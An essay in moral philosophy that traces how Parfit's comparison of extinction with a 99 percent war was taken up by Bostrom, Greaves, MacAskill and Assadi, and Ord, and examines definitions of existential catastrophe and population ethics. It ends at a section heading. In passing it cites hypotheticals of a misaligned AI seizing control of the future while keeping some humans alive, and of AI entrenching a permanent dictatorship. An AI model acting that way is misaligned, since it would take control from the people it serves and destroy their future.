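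But some people now alive might benefit. Researchers might learn to halt ageing, or a technological "singularity", a sudden acceleration of progress, might arrive within decades. Because such forecasts have often been wrong, Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1 percent. The people who lived to see it might have billions of years of subjective life and far greater mental powers. He admitted that extra money does little for someone already rich, but advanced technology might provide new ways to turn resources into well-being. If each person's benefit keeps growing with the resources available, even a 1 percent chance of such a future would be worth an astronomical amount to people alive today.

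They would then have a strong reason to want the technology soon, because anyone who dies before it arrives gets nothing. Roughly 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so if success is otherwise nearly certain, a year's delay is about as bad for existing people as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. A total utilitarian would accept ten million years of delay to avoid that much risk. Bostrom did not calculate the rate for existing people, but it makes his conclusion more precise. He held that a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed when the two conflict, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of their dying in a catastrophe.

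In a footnote to this argument, Bostrom observed that present actions change which sperm fertilises which egg, so they will typically leave no future person better or worse off. He inferred that future people give someone who holds a person-affecting view almost no reason to act. Parfit had used the same fact, which underlies his Non-Identity Problem, as a reason to reject such views.

The person-affecting version does not support Parfit's comparison either. A war that killed 99 percent of people would deprive them of their chance at an enormously long life, and extinction would deprive only the other 1 percent. The difference between peace and the war would therefore be 99 times the difference between the war and extinction, just as it is in a count of deaths. Someone who accepts this version has a strong reason to prevent extinction, but almost as strong a reason to prevent the war.

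### What the 2013 quotation leaves out

By the time he quoted Parfit, Bostrom was arguing more generally that an existential catastrophe would be especially bad because it would destroy the future. He introduced the comparison by saying that Parfit had "made a similar point". A graph in the paper plots world population over the previous century, and the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Holocaust barely show on it. Bostrom warned against picturing an existential catastrophe as something a little worse than these.

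Bostrom then quoted the three outcomes, Parfit's question about the two differences, and Parfit's answer. He used an ellipsis to replace the sentences in which Parfit explained that two very different groups of people hold his view and would appeal to the same fact. Bostrom resumed with that fact, that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years, and stopped at the "fraction of a second". He left out the next two paragraphs, in which Parfit described what the utilitarians and the admirers of the ideal goods would each regret about extinction.

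The part of the passage that remains in the quotation is almost entirely about time. A reader who knows only the quotation can see that Parfit thought a vast stretch of history was at stake, but not what he thought would make it valuable. Bostrom had given his own answer a few pages earlier. He supposed that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. So the reader goes from Parfit's remark about a fraction of a second to a calculation that only the first of his two groups would think of doing.

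The quotation is fair in most respects. The ellipsis marks the cut, and Bostrom described his value assumptions as a simplified version of one important class of theories, without claiming that Parfit held them. In a footnote, he also promised to consider existential risk from other perspectives later in the paper. But the cut removes much of what made Parfit's argument persuasive to non-utilitarians.

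Bostrom's quotation also differs slightly in its verbs, which makes no difference to the argument. It has "as we now can, this outcome will be much worse", while another version of Parfit's text has "could" and "would". Parfit corrected the book for later printings, which may explain the difference. The version on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium also has "can" and "will", so the change is probably not Bostrom's own slip, though the blog's author could have copied the wording from Bostrom's preprint. The blog also leaves out the two groups and the billion years.

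### From a billion years to 10⁵² lives

Bostrom converted Parfit's billion years into a number of lives by assuming a population size. If the Earth can support at least one billion people for at least one billion years, there could be at least 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. A population of one billion is a cautious assumption, since about seven billion people were alive when he wrote.

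Bostrom then estimated how many lives there could be if humanity spread beyond the Earth. One estimate covers biological humans across the reachable universe. It assumes that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years, and gives 10³⁴ years of life. The other replaces biological humans with digital minds running on computers powered by stars, and gives 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

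| Possible future | Main assumptions | Lives of 100 years | Gain from lowering the risk by one millionth of a percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on Earth | 1 billion people for 1 billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10⁸ lives |
| Biological humans in space | 10¹⁶ planets, each like the Earth in the row above | 10³² | 10²⁴ lives |
| Digital minds in space | 10²⁵ minds for each star, for 5 billion years | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁴ lives |

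Bostrom's figure for digital minds is consistent with the assumptions in his footnotes. His estimate for biological humans implies 10¹⁶ habitable planets and therefore about 10¹⁹ stars. With 10²⁵ minds for each star and five billion years of starlight, the total is 5 × 10⁵³ years of life, close to his 10⁵⁴. But he also gave the total as 10⁷¹ computer operations, which is too low. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, 10⁵⁴ years of thought would take about 3 × 10⁷⁸ operations. Multiplying 10⁵⁴ by 10¹⁷ without converting years into seconds gives the printed number.

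Bostrom used these totals to calculate the value of a small reduction in risk. One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸ as a probability. Multiplying that by the 10¹⁶ lives possible on Earth gives 10⁸, or 100 million lives. Bostrom correctly described this as at least a hundred times the value of a million lives.

Bostrom's second calculation contains a mistake. He gave the figure of 10⁵² lives only a 1 percent chance of being right, which leaves an expected 10⁵⁰ lives. He then considered lowering the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which would save an expected 10³⁰ lives. But he wrote that this reduction would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. The correct result is ten billion times larger, so the error makes his case look weaker than his own assumptions imply.

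Bostrom also thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its effect on the total risk, for better or worse, than through the lives themselves. A billion is 10⁻⁷ of the 10¹⁶ lives in the Earth-only future, so the indirect effect is larger if saving those people raises or lowers the total risk by more than one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point. It is hard to imagine so large a change in the world's population not shifting the risk by at least that much, though nobody would know in which direction.

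Bostrom's totals add a great deal to Parfit's comparison if peace makes the long future certain and the survivors of the 99 percent war are sure to recover. The war would kill about 4.75 billion people, and extinction would then prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, so the second difference is about two million times the first. With 10⁵² lives the ratio is larger still. But if the survivors have only a 90 percent chance of recovery, the ratio falls to about nine to one with either total, because a larger future increases both differences in the same proportion. The totals matter most for a question that Parfit did not ask in his last two pages, which is how preventing extinction compares with other ways of doing good.

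### What the sums assume

The sums depend on several premises that are missing from Parfit's passage, or that he attributed only to utilitarians. One is that value is additive, so that 10⁵² lives are 10³⁶ times as good as 10¹⁶ lives of the same quality. Someone who cares about the greatest scientific and artistic achievements has no reason to accept that multiplier. Additive value also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

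McMahan's empty planet becomes a much larger problem with these numbers. If humanity lived happily on Earth for a billion years and never left, it would have 10¹⁶ lives out of a possible 10⁵². Someone who judged outcomes only by adding up lives would have to call that almost as great a loss as extinction tomorrow. McMahan could deny this, because he also counted the meaning of existing lives and the development of culture, neither of which would end if people stayed on Earth. The simple case that Bostrom used for his calculations doesn't allow this reply.

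He also assumed that a life is worth the same whenever someone lives it. With a discount of 1 percent a year, a population of a billion lasting a billion years would be worth only as much as the same population lasting 100 years without a discount. The 10¹⁶ lives would then count as 10⁹, fewer than the number of people alive in 2013. Many philosophers think it is unjustified to discount well-being merely because it comes later, and Bostrom noted in 2003 that utilitarians commonly reject the practice. But the size of his result depends heavily on whether they are right.

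The largest totals require digital minds whose lives are as valuable as human ones. Without them, the estimate for space falls from 10⁵² lives to 10³², and if people never leave the Earth it falls to 10¹⁶. Bostrom's first sum counts only biological humans on Earth. It is a much closer extension of Parfit's 1984 passage than the second sum, because that passage also covers only life on Earth.

Finally, Bostrom multiplied values by probabilities, which Parfit had not done in the passage. The result is an expected value, the average outcome over a very large number of similar cases. An action that lowers the risk by 10⁻²⁰ will almost certainly change nothing, so its whole value comes from a tiny chance of making an enormous difference. Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that theories which add up value have unresolved problems with infinite amounts and very small chances, but set them aside.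 These problems are much less serious for his first calculation than for his second, because 10⁻⁸ is a trillion times greater than 10⁻²⁰.

### Maxipok

Bostrom used the size of the loss to derive a rule for people who act out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole. He called it maxipok, short for maximising the probability of an "OK" outcome, meaning any future without an existential catastrophe. He had put the idea more forcefully in 2003, when he told standard utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

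In the 2013 version, Bostrom described maxipok as at best "a rule of thumb or a *prima facie* suggestion", because there are clearly other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He meant it to help set priorities. He argued that people's altruism is limited, and that if making humanity safer does far more expected good than the alternatives, they would do well to focus on it.

He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the principle of choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst possible outcome of every action includes extinction, because nobody can remove every risk of it. For example, a change in the vacuum of space that began a billion years ago in a distant galaxy could reach the Earth at any moment, and no human precaution would stop it. People following maximin would therefore choose whatever is best if extinction is coming anyway, which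 Bostrom joked means that everyone should start partying, while people following maxipok would try to make extinction less likely.

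## How did extinction become one kind of lost potential?

Under maxipok, people should make an existential catastrophe less likely, so what they should do depends on what counts as one. The worst outcome in Parfit's comparison was the death of everyone. Bostrom's category of existential risks included more than extinction from the beginning, and he introduced it by comparing risks to humanity with risks to a single person.

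### The definitions from 2002 to 2020

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims could recover. A recession in one country is local and "endurable", while a genocide is local and "terminal". His examples of terminal outcomes for an individual were death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. Someone serving a life sentence is still alive but has permanently lost most of the life they hoped to lead.

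An existential risk is a terminal risk to humanity as a whole. Bostrom defined it as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Annihilation corresponds to a person's death, and curtailed potential to brain injury or life in prison.

Bostrom divided existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, alluding to T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper. A bang is sudden extinction. He defined the other three in terms of "posthumanity", his word for a society of beings with much longer lives and much greater mental and physical powers than people have today. In a crunch, humanity survives but never becomes posthuman. In a shriek, it becomes posthuman but achieves only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually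 and irrevocably loses almost everything of value.

In 2013, Bostrom rewrote the definition to cover threats of "premature extinction" and of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" matters because humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, if only because the universe will run down, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Bostrom also replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest level feasible. His new classes were extinction before maturity, permanent stagnation below maturity, maturity in a badly flawed form, and the ruin of a civilisation that had reached maturity in good shape.

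Bostrom's definitions list extinction and lost potential as alternatives, joined by "or". In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves explains that Ord left out extinction because mentioning it was superfluous, since humanity's potential is also gone if humanity is extinct. This made extinction one kind of lost potential by definition. Ord's other two kinds are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia.

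| Classification | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Bang | An engineered virus kills everyone. |
| | Crunch | Civilisation collapses, and the survivors have too little coal and oil to rebuild industry. |
| | Shriek | A human mind running on a computer becomes all-powerful and arranges the world to suit itself. |
| | Whimper | Competition slowly eliminates everyone who spends time on play, art or anything else unproductive. |
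| Bostrom, 2013 | Human extinction | An asteroid kills everyone. |
| | Permanent stagnation | Technology levels off slightly above today's and never advances again. |
| | Flawed realisation | Machines that have no conscious experiences replace people. |
| | Subsequent ruination | A flourishing civilisation with mature technology destroys itself in a war. |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction | Nobody survives a nuclear winter. |
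| | Unrecoverable collapse | People survive, but never again have cities or science. |
| | Unrecoverable dystopia | A totalitarian government takes permanent control of the world. |

Not everyone uses the wider meaning of "existential risk". The review article *Extinction of the human species* mentions collapse and dystopia, but then uses the term interchangeably with "extinction risk". Greaves has some sympathy for people who find "existential" an odd word for disasters that humanity survives, though she keeps the word for continuity.

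### Where Parfit's two groups disagree

Parfit's argument gives those who accept it a clear reason to treat extinction as one kind of lost potential. If extinction is bad mainly because of the future it removes, then anything else that removes as much of the future is about as bad. Let V be the value of the future humanity would otherwise have, and W the value of the future that remains after some disaster. The loss from extinction is V, and the loss from the disaster is V − W. If W is close to zero, the two losses are nearly equal. If W is negative, because most future people live in misery, the disaster is worse than extinction.

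Parfit's 99 percent war already leads to this result if the survivors never recover. But the reasoning works only when W is small compared with V, and his two groups would measure W differently. Utilitarians would measure it by how much happiness remains, and people who value Sidgwick's "ideal goods" by which discoveries, works of art and moral improvements are still possible.

Suppose technology levels off soon, and ten billion contented people then live on Earth at any one time for a billion years. Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, this is permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe. But it would contain 10¹⁷ lives of 100 years each, ten times as many as Bostrom estimated for humans who stay on Earth. Utilitarians who considered only the Earth, as Parfit did in 1984, would find little or nothing missing. The stagnant world looks like a disaster only when compared with the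 futures in space that Bostrom added. His largest estimate for those is 10⁵² lives, which is 10³⁵ times as many.

For people who value the ideal goods, the size of the loss would depend on what else stopped when technology levelled off. If nothing else did, mathematicians could still prove theorems, novelists could still surpass earlier novelists, and people could still move towards a just worldwide community. Sciences that need ever more powerful instruments would suffer most. But culture might freeze as well, as it does in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, which Bostrom gave as an example of a crunch. Then there would be no further achievements, and the loss would be almost as great as in extinction.

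The utilitarians would still count 10¹⁷ happy lives in that frozen world. So the two groups agree about extinction but can disagree completely about a catastrophe that people survive.

Both groups would still agree that the worst outcomes, such as a permanent tyranny that made most people miserable and suppressed science and art, would be close to a total loss. Ord described an unrecoverable dystopia as a world "with little or no value", so Parfit's reasoning can safely be extended to it. The contented, stagnant world has far more value than that. Its people haven't gone extinct and its civilization hasn't collapsed, so it fits none of Ord's three kinds of catastrophe.

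Even so, his general definition might include it. Ord wrote that humanity loses about one part in five billion of its potential each year as the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, and that "it is this relative reduction in our potential that matters". If potential includes those galaxies, a humanity that could never leave the Earth would have lost almost all of its potential.

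### Why technological maturity?

Bostrom used technological maturity as the standard mainly because of how much good it would make possible. A mature civilisation could settle other star systems and would get far more value from the same matter and energy. Permanently losing the chance to reach maturity would therefore be, on the face of it, an enormous loss.

Bostrom also argued that because people today may be badly confused about what is good, they should leave their descendants with great powers and the inclination to use them wisely. This argument doesn't depend on adding up lives, and someone who cares about the ideal goods could accept it. But it supports keeping maturity within reach, which is different from reaching it. Suppose that the ten billion people on the stagnant Earth could develop more advanced technology whenever they liked, but every generation decided against it. They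 would never have lost the option, but by Bostrom's definition they would still have suffered an existential catastrophe, because humanity would survive without ever reaching maturity.

Bostrom's 2002 definition has a similar problem. One of his crunches is "technological arrest", in which the transition to a posthuman world proves too difficult for people ever to make. If the transition is that difficult, humanity never had that potential and cannot lose it. Bostrom also used the definition to defend technology against the charge that it creates most of the danger. Under it, he argued, failing to develop a technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, so without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding one. That follows from the definition, but it gives people who doubt that a posthuman future would be better no reason to want the technology.

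Three of the 2002 classes rest on the assumption that a successful history normally includes creating enhanced beings, which fits the worldview Beard and Torres call "techno-utopian". But someone who thinks ordinary human lives can be excellent has little reason to call a billion years of them a failure.

A thought experiment in MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) supports that reaction. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live at any one time, with peace, freedom and a restored natural world. By their common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving this up for a 0.1 percent chance of reaching it and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. Their utopia is better than the stagnant world, and its science and technology still advance. But if a modest future can have a large share of the value of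 the best one, a civilisation could fall far short of Bostrom's standard without suffering a catastrophe.

Someone who simply adds up lives must judge such gambles very differently. If the best future has 10⁵² lives, they should give up the stagnant world's 10¹⁷ for any chance of the best future above one in 10³⁵, even if everyone dies when the gamble fails. Most people would find that absurd. The obvious way to avoid this conclusion is to cap how good a future can be, but MacAskill and Assadi think a cap has serious problems of its own. For example, the best thing to do today could then depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens had lived.

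### What "potential" measures

Even without a technological standard, the word "potential" is ambiguous. On one reading, humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Greaves tests this reading with a totalitarian government that takes over the world and has only about a 1 percent chance of ever losing power. The best possible future is still as good as before, because people might overthrow the government and go on to achieve it. On this reading, the takeover destroys no potential, although it makes a good future very unlikely.

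On another reading, potential is how well things would probably go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves thinks this reading leaves out some of the disasters that people most want to prevent. A permanent dictatorship, for example, is a catastrophe largely because nobody expects humanity to act as well as it could under one.

Greaves concludes that potential makes most sense as expected value. If a good future worth 100 has an 80 percent chance and every other future is worth nothing, the expected value is 80. After the takeover, it might be 1. She thinks it would be clearer to define existential catastrophe directly by expected value and leave "potential" out of the official definition.

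Greaves also considers defining a catastrophe by the value an event actually destroys. But helping someone across the road could change who is later born and so lead to a dictatorship a century afterwards. She finds it a little strange to call that help a catastrophe, but doesn't rule it out.

Any of these definitions needs a threshold. Let E(now) be the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) its expected value if some event C happened, and E(X) its expected value if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. On Greaves's approach, C is an existential catastrophe if

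E(now) − E(C) > α × (E(now) − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. She suggests 90 percent, but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable. If E(now) is 100 and E(X) is 0, an event that reduced the expected value to 40 would be a catastrophe at the lower threshold but not at the higher one.

This test distinguishes better between cases of permanent stagnation. Suppose that a technologically mature future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0 and permanent stagnation is worth 0.3. If humanity has a 50 percent chance of reaching maturity and will otherwise stagnate, the expected value is 0.65. An event that made stagnation certain would reduce this to 0.3, a loss of 54 percent. If the chance of maturity had been only 10 percent, the expected value would fall from 0.37 to 0.3, a loss of 19 percent, which is too small to count at either threshold. But if the stagnant world is worth only 10⁻³⁵, as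 the count of lives implies, the loss is almost total even if the chance of maturity was one in a million. Stagnation is therefore a catastrophe for anyone who accepts Bostrom's largest figures, while for others it depends on how good the stagnant world is and how likely anything better was.

Stagnation might also involve no event at all. Greaves discusses the settlement of space, which might be an "existential eucatastrophe", a term Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested for events as good as existential catastrophes are bad. She points out that someone could accept this without calling the failure to settle space a catastrophe, because never settling space is not an event. A particular event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

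The choice of probabilities also matters. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out, their expectations for the future collapse. A definition based on how news of an event changes people's expectations would count this discovery as a catastrophe. Greaves prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, which assesses what the event itself would change. Under this method, the dictatorship's takeover counts as a catastrophe, but the discovery that it is permanent doesn't.

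Greaves's preferred definition also requires the loss to be permanent. Without that condition, it would include a case where a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, and history then returns to normal. The suffering could outweigh the value of the whole future, but the future would be intact. Greaves thinks it reasonable to leave out such an unrealistic case so that the term refers to the dangers that worry people in practice.

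Using extinction as the benchmark brings in a value judgement, because it identifies very bad events only if extinction is itself very bad. Bostrom recognised this in 2002. He wrote that if it really were better not to exist, a collective decision to die out would be no disaster, and his definition of a bang assumes otherwise. Greaves adds that people who are unsure whether extinction would be bad may still dread a permanent tyranny. They can reject Parfit's ranking of the two wars and still find the wider category useful, but they would need a benchmark other than extinction.

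### Whose potential?

Bostrom's definitions refer to "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of *Homo sapiens*. He explained in 2013 that the boundaries of a biological species need not match what people have reason to value. If people evolved or redesigned themselves until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, that would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Ord uses "humanity" in a similarly broad sense. Greaves adds the word "sentient", because intelligent beings with no capacity for well-being would lack much of what makes humans matter.

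This change fits Parfit's argument well. A being doesn't have to be human to be happy or make scientific discoveries, so both of his groups could regard a world of non-human descendants as a continuation of history. They would still need to know whether those descendants were happy, or what they achieved.

Taken literally, though, Bostrom's 2002 phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" is too broad. If humans died out and another intelligent species evolved on Earth millions of years later, such life would in a sense have survived, even though human history had ended.

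Under the broad meaning, an existential catastrophe can also happen while *Homo sapiens* survives. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a misaligned AI that takes control and makes the future almost worthless, but keeps some humans alive, as people have done with giant pandas. They conclude that human extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential catastrophe.

### Losses below the threshold

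All these definitions require a drastic loss. But if the value of the whole future is what matters, a small permanent loss could matter a great deal too. A 1 percent risk of losing everything reduces the expected value of the future by 1 percent, and so does a change that is certain to make the whole future 1 percent worse.

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral dissertation on which Parfit commented, used the idea of a "trajectory change" to cover both existential catastrophes and other lasting changes to the future. The world's trajectory is a rough summary of how things go over time, and Beckstead suggests picturing it as a set of graphs of things such as wealth, technology, happiness and culture. Many good acts only move the world along its existing trajectory a little faster. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb is an example,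 because someone else would have invented it if he had not. A trajectory change alters the shape of the graphs. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme case. Beckstead also gives the example of writing the US Constitution, because the framers could easily have produced a different document and later generations have found it hard to change.

Utilitarians think extinction is so bad because it reduces the total happiness of the future, and a future that is 1 percent worse throughout also reduces that total. People who care mainly about humanity's greatest achievements have less reason to mind such a future, unless the difference affects those achievements.

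MacAskill and Assadi show how a threshold can lead to the wrong choice. In their example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would make the future 5 percent worse at all times. Suppose that, without the world government, the future is worth 100 if humanity survives. Removing the risk adds 1 to the expected value and authoritarian rule subtracts 5, so the expected value falls from 99 to 95. Someone following Maxipok would still choose the world government, because a loss of 5 percent is not drastic enough to be an existential catastrophe.

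Bostrom has acknowledged this limit. In a comment that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he said the concept is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. He also mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually approach the best course, in which case a 5 percent loss would not last. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this because, for instance, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might use their share well.

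Small trajectory changes are hard to plan in practice. Beckstead observed that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life. The framers of a constitution may know that their decisions could last for centuries without knowing which clauses will do good. Listing specific extinction threats and looking for ways to reduce them is easier, so Beckstead considered this potentially the most attractive way to influence the far future. For smaller changes, he suggested indirect methods, such as better education, better political systems and the spread of humanitarian values.

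## What did Ord add in The Precipice?

Ord studied under Parfit at Oxford and calls him a mentor in chapter 2 of *The Precipice*, the chapter that explains why existential catastrophe would be so bad. Ord retells Parfit's comparison in his own words, whereas Bostrom had quoted it. Ord then adds reasons for protecting humanity that don't depend on how much history lies ahead.

### Two wars and no peace

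Ord asks the reader to imagine a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and begins a dark age. After some centuries, the survivors rebuild civilisation to its former level. He then asks how much worse it would be if a war killed everyone. Both wars would kill billions, but the second would kill tens of millions more and also destroy humanity's future.

Ord leaves out peace, so he doesn't ask readers which of two differences is greater. That question made Parfit's version surprising, because most people give the answer he thought wrong. Ord claims only that extinction is far worse than a war from which humanity recovers, which is easier to accept. He also states that the survivors recover, which Parfit needed to assume but didn't say.

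Ord argues separately that real survivors would recover, since stipulating a recovery doesn't show that they would. He notes that civilisation has arisen independently at least seven times. Survivors would also have crops, livestock and the contents of the ruins, and could get iron from old rails more easily than people once smelted it from ore. He expects them to find coal in abandoned stockpiles and mines, a more hopeful view of fuel than the one in the script that summarised MacAskill's chapter on collapse.

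Ord treats Parfit as one of several sources of the argument. He quotes Schell's comparison of extinction to a death in the cradle to convey how early in its history humanity might die. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he said the astronomer Carl Sagan did conceptual work in the 1980s "very similar to the work done by Derek Parfit". But the first sentence of the book, "If all goes well, human history is just beginning", closely resembles the title of Parfit's last section. Ord leaves out the other half of that title, about the history of ethics, though ethics plays a large part in his plan for humanity.

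### Five reasons to protect humanity

Ord's first reason for preventing extinction is the harm to people now alive. A nuclear winter, an engineered pandemic or a war with new weapons could kill seven billion people this century, many of them through hunger, burns or disease. This reason doesn't come from Parfit's passage, which is about what makes extinction worse than the deaths alone. It also applies only to violent extinction, and Ord points out that humanity could in theory die out painlessly if everyone decided not to have children.

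The loss of the future moves Ord most, and he follows Parfit closely on this point. He expects most of humanity's flourishing to lie ahead, along with its greatest achievements, most just societies and most remarkable discoveries. That list includes what each of Parfit's two groups values. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen groups Ord's discussion with Parfit's book and Bostrom's 2003 paper as works that value survival for the number of flourishing lives it would allow. That describes Bostrom well, but it leaves out the ideal goods, which both Parfit and Ord included.

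Ord also defends an assumption implicit in Parfit's passage, that well-being matters equally whenever it occurs. If his wife fell ill at a conference in Kenya, he would care as much as if she were at home in Oxford, and he thinks distance in time matters no more than distance in space. At the discount rate of 5 percent a year that economists often use, the whole future is worth only about 20 times as much as next year. Ord thinks it is a mistake to discount well-being this way, because sparing one person a headache a million years from now would then matter more than saving a billion people from terrible suffering two million years from now.

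When he was younger, Ord took comfort in the thought that extinction might not be bad, because nobody would be left to suffer. He now compares this to Epicurus's argument that death isn't bad for the person who dies. If Ord walked into traffic and died, his life would be worse because it would contain less good, and he thinks the same is true of humanity if it dies out this century. This comparison requires Ord to treat humanity as a single subject with a life of its own, because people who never exist lose nothing, unlike someone who dies young and loses the years they would have had. Someone with a person-affecting view has no reason to treat humanity that way.

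His third reason is a debt to the past. Ord quotes the political philosopher Edmund Burke, who in 1790 described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. He also quotes the Roman philosopher Seneca, who expected the study of the heavens to take many generations. After his daughter was born, Ord thanked his own parents and apologised that he could never repay them. They told him that children pass such a debt on rather than repay it. Extinction would cut short the projects that earlier generations began and trusted later ones to continue. It would also end any chance for humanity to make amends for wrongs such as genocide and the destruction of nature.

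Parfit's passage mentions the past few thousand years only to show how short they are, and he did not suggest that anyone owes anything to the dead. Bostrom had already added the idea of obligations to past generations in 2013, when he wrote that people might have "custodial duties" to pass on what their ancestors left them. In *A Partnership for the Ages*, Dees defends Burke's partnership in more detail, arguing that people have obligations both to leave the world a decent place and to respect the legacy of the past. But Dees is especially interested in what holds nations together, while Ord needs a partnership of the whole species.

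Ord also judges humanity's character as if humanity were one person, an impulsive adolescent with most of its life ahead. It is imprudent when it neglects dangers to its entire future, and impatient when it favours the present generation too heavily. He calls the qualities it needs "civilisational virtues". In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he recommended asking how a wiser humanity would act if it considered every generation, past and future. Parfit's passage contains no such judgement of character. He compared outcomes, whereas recklessness is a fault even when luck prevents any harm.

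The fifth reason is that humans may be alone in the universe. If no other beings can tell right from wrong, our extinction would end all moral action. If no others can do science, nobody would ever understand the universe. This reason is only slightly connected to Parfit's passage, because his second group would value scientific discoveries whether or not anyone else was making them. It also depends on whether such beings exist elsewhere, which nobody knows, and it would be much weaker if astronomers found another civilisation.

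### What the wider case gives up

Bostrom's 2013 calculations were for people who think value adds up across lives. He listed other reasons to prevent extinction, including religious ones, but didn't include them in his calculations. Ord's case can persuade someone who rejects adding up value across lives, and he says a person need not be a longtermist to take existential risk seriously.

Ord gives up the scale of Bostrom's argument. The debt to past generations is the same whether the future would last a thousand years or a billion. Counting the people now alive gives a definite figure, but one far smaller than Bostrom's. Lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 70 of seven billion people. By Bostrom's count, the same reduction is worth 100 million lives even if humanity never leaves the Earth.

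Ord can rely on the smaller figure because he thinks the risk is large, about one in six this century for all existential catastrophes. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 70 million lives in the present generation alone, which is a strong reason to act even without considering the distant future. If the risk is much lower than Ord thinks, or much harder to reduce, his case again depends on the distant future.

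The five reasons cover less of moral philosophy than they seem to. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepted that the debt to the past has a "deontological flavor", meaning that it concerns duties instead of results, but thought it untypical of that tradition. Many deontologists hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. If people deflect an asteroid that would have ended all life on Earth, they are partly responsible for every later life, including those too miserable to be worth living. If they do nothing, they merely allow the impact. The example shows that a common deontological principle can count against preventing extinction, though it is strained because doing nothing also leaves billions of living people to die.

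### Does population ethics make a practical difference?

Parfit sought an account of beneficence, Theory X, that would settle how many people there should be. He never found it, and Ord does not claim to have done so. In *Appendix B*, Ord (2020) compares the total view with theories that average well-being and with person-affecting views. He argues that person-affecting views have implausible implications, particularly about why people should avoid creating miserable lives. He concludes that preventing extinction is morally imperative even though some theories imply indifference to it.

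In chapter 2, Ord addresses people who remain unconvinced. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter whether future people exist may still care how well they live if they do. That person should want to prevent an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Most things that threaten extinction also threaten such a collapse, so he concludes that "there is not much practical difference".

Aird (2021), in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, supports Ord's priorities but doubts this step. One problem is that the loss is much smaller if only the quality of lives counts, and not the number. Suppose that ten million foragers live in a ruined world at any one time for a billion years, each with a life half as good as it might have been. There would be 10¹⁴ such lives, and the loss of quality would equal 5 × 10¹³ full lives. The total view also counts the lives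 that the collapse would prevent, which are nearly all of the 10¹⁶ that Bostrom thought possible on Earth, so the loss is about 200 times as large. Someone who counts only the smaller loss might reasonably prefer work with more predictable results, such as improving animal welfare.

Aird also considers people who accept an asymmetry between adding happy lives, which they think doesn't make the world better, and adding miserable ones, which they think makes it worse. If the foragers' lives were worth living, these people would not object to the collapse on behalf of future generations. They would focus on preventing futures full of suffering.

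Finally, Aird doubts that a permanent collapse is as likely as Ord's shortcut requires, because survivors might well either die out or recover within a few thousand years. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013, arguing that humanity is less likely to stay at an intermediate level of technology over longer periods. Ord's own optimism about rebuilding makes this problem worse. If survivors nearly always recover, Parfit's comparison holds, but permanent collapses are rare and give people with person-affecting views little reason to share Ord's priorities.

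The asymmetry can even reverse the conclusion. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explained that someone who accepts it may think continued survival adds a great many miserable lives and no good that could offset them. They would then consider a peaceful extinction, for example through sterilisation everyone agreed to, better than survival. They would still want to prevent a permanent dystopia, so moral theories agree more widely about dystopia than about extinction.

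Ord replies that even if the asymmetry is correct, humanity has a reason to survive, because its descendants might one day relieve the suffering of alien species. The reviewer objected that this would mean creating miserable lives for a mere chance of helping beings who may not exist. Ord's better reply is that nobody can be certain of the asymmetry. If humanity survives, it can still choose a peaceful end later, but it can't reverse extinction.

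### From Parfit's hopes for ethics to the Long Reflection

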